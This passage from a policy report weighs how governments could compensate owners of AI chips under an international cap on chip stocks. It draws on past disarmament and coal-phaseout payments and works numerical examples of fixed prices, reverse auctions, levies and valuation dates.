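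The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other. Members of a chip agreement could avoid some claims by stating in its text that a lawful reduction is not expropriation, and by setting the compensation themselves.

### How governments paid for earlier reductions

| Programme | Approximate payments | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nunn–Lugar aid, from 1991 | $8–10 billion over two decades | Dismantling work and security |
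| Russian weapons uranium, 1993–2013 | $17 billion | The material, as reactor fuel |
| Aid for destroying Russian chemical weapons, to 2017 | Over $1 billion | Destruction plants and equipment |
| First German hard-coal auction, 2020 | €317 million | The owners' agreement to stop burning coal |

The US Nunn–Lugar programme paid for equipment and contractors to dismantle Soviet weapons. It helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. The United States funded this work because the former Soviet states were short of money and the weapons might otherwise have stayed in poorly guarded stores. It did not pay Russia for the value of the missiles.

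Foreign aid for destroying Russia's chemical weapons worked in the same way. The United States gave about a billion dollars, mainly for a plant at Shchuchye, and Germany, Britain, Canada and others also contributed. Russia paid most of the cost itself and destroyed the last of its declared 40,000 tonnes in 2017, five years after its extended deadline. Aid like this would do little for chip owners, because destroying chips costs little compared with their value.

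The uranium purchase paid Russia for 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia diluted the uranium and sold it through an American company to power stations, and for years this fuel supplied around a tenth of US electricity. American taxpayers did not have to cover the whole price, since the power stations needed fuel anyway. Chips have a civilian market too, but a chip sold to a hospital can still be used to train a model, while diluted uranium is hard to turn back into bomb material.

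Germany's coal auctions are the closest precedent, because the government paid private owners to give up working equipment. Plant owners named the price at which they would stop burning hard coal, and the government ranked the bids by cost and expected cuts in emissions. In the first round it accepted bids for about 4,800 megawatts at an average of €66,000 per megawatt, below the ceiling of €165,000. One winner, the Moorburg plant in Hamburg, had been open for only five years. The ceiling fell in later rounds, and owners that waited too long faced closure without payment. For lignite, a dirtier type of coal, the government negotiated directly with two large companies and agreed to pay up to €4.35 billion.

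### Choosing a way to pay

A fixed price is quick, but the government has to guess what it should be. Suppose a country must remove one million chips, and four companies could each give up 400,000. The companies would accept at least $12,000, $18,000, $25,000 and $40,000 per chip, depending on how much they need the chips. To get enough chips at a fixed price, the government would have to offer $25,000 each, for a total of $25 billion.

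In a reverse auction, where sellers compete to offer the lowest price, the government would pay only $17 billion if all four owners bid honestly, but they probably would not. If any two of them refused to sell below $40,000 a chip, the other two could supply only 800,000 chips. A threat of later closure without payment, like Germany's, would weaken this strategy. Auctions also suit a national cap better than a corporate one, because under a corporate cap each company has its own excess to remove and doesn't have to compete.

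Tax relief spreads the cost over several years but is worth more to profitable companies. At the US corporate rate of 21%, a deduction of $31,250 is worth about $6,600. Many American owners can already deduct the full price of new equipment in the year they buy it, so they would have nothing left to deduct when they destroyed it. The government would need to create a new tax credit and pay it in cash to companies without profits.

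Owners could also exchange chips for time on monitored computers. A company that gave up 500,000 chips might get to use 200,000 in a monitored facility for three years. At $2.74 per chip per hour, that access is worth about $14 billion, compared with a resale value of $8.75 billion for the surrendered chips. This arrangement would keep customers' services running but carry the same risk of seizure as any other monitored use.

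A levy on the chips that owners may keep would make those who gain from scarcity compensate owners whose chips are removed. How well this works depends on how large a share of chips is removed. The table assumes a world stock of 30 million H100-equivalents, a payment of $17,500 for each one removed, and a levy spread over five years.

| Removed | Total payment | Levy per remaining chip | Levy per hour |
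|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $17.5 billion | $600 | $0.01 |
| 10 million | $175 billion | $8,750 | $0.20 |
| 25 million | $437.5 billion | $87,500 | $2.00 |

The levy would hardly matter to an owner that charges $2.74 an hour if the cut were small, but a large cut would take most of the rent unless scarcity drove rents much higher. Taxpayers would probably have to pay for any cap low enough to remove most of the world's chips.

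For a corporate cap, paying owners a fixed price at resale value seems most practical, with a levy covering as much of the cost as possible. The government could add loan guarantees for owners that owe more than they receive, which would cost less than paying every owner the price of new chips.

### Payment as a reason to buy early

A promise of payment reduces the risk of buying chips ahead of a cap. In the earlier example of a company that bought after the baseline date, an extra chip cost $35,000 to buy and hold, and the company had a 10% chance of keeping it and earning $60,000. With compensation, the company would also have a 90% chance of being paid for giving up the chip.

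| Payment if the company must give up the chip | Expected payment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $29,000 loss |
| New price, $31,250 | $28,100 | $900 loss |
| Resale price, $17,500 | $15,800 | $13,200 loss |
| Resale price, falling 5% a month during year-long talks | $8,500 | $20,500 loss |

If the company could also earn $15,000 from the chip before the cap began, a promise to pay either full price would make buying the chip profitable. The payments would then encourage companies to add to the stock of chips that the government was trying to reduce.

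A valuation date can prevent this if it determines both which chips qualify and their price. Owners would get nothing for chips they ordered after the date. For older chips, they would get the market value from before news of the cap affected prices. If the date fixed only the price, companies that bought chips after it would still recover most of their loss. In the United States, courts usually value property on the day the government takes it, so owners might challenge an earlier date if prices had since risen for unrelated reasons. But a company that bought chips after a public warning would find it harder to claim that the cap upset its reasonable expectations.

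Lowering the price paid for surrendered chips over time helps most if the price starts to fall when the talks begin. If it started to fall only when the cap took effect, a company could buy chips during the talks and surrender them on the cap's first day for the full amount. Further declines after the cap takes effect would give owners a reason to surrender their excess chips quickly, as Germany's falling price ceilings did for coal plants.
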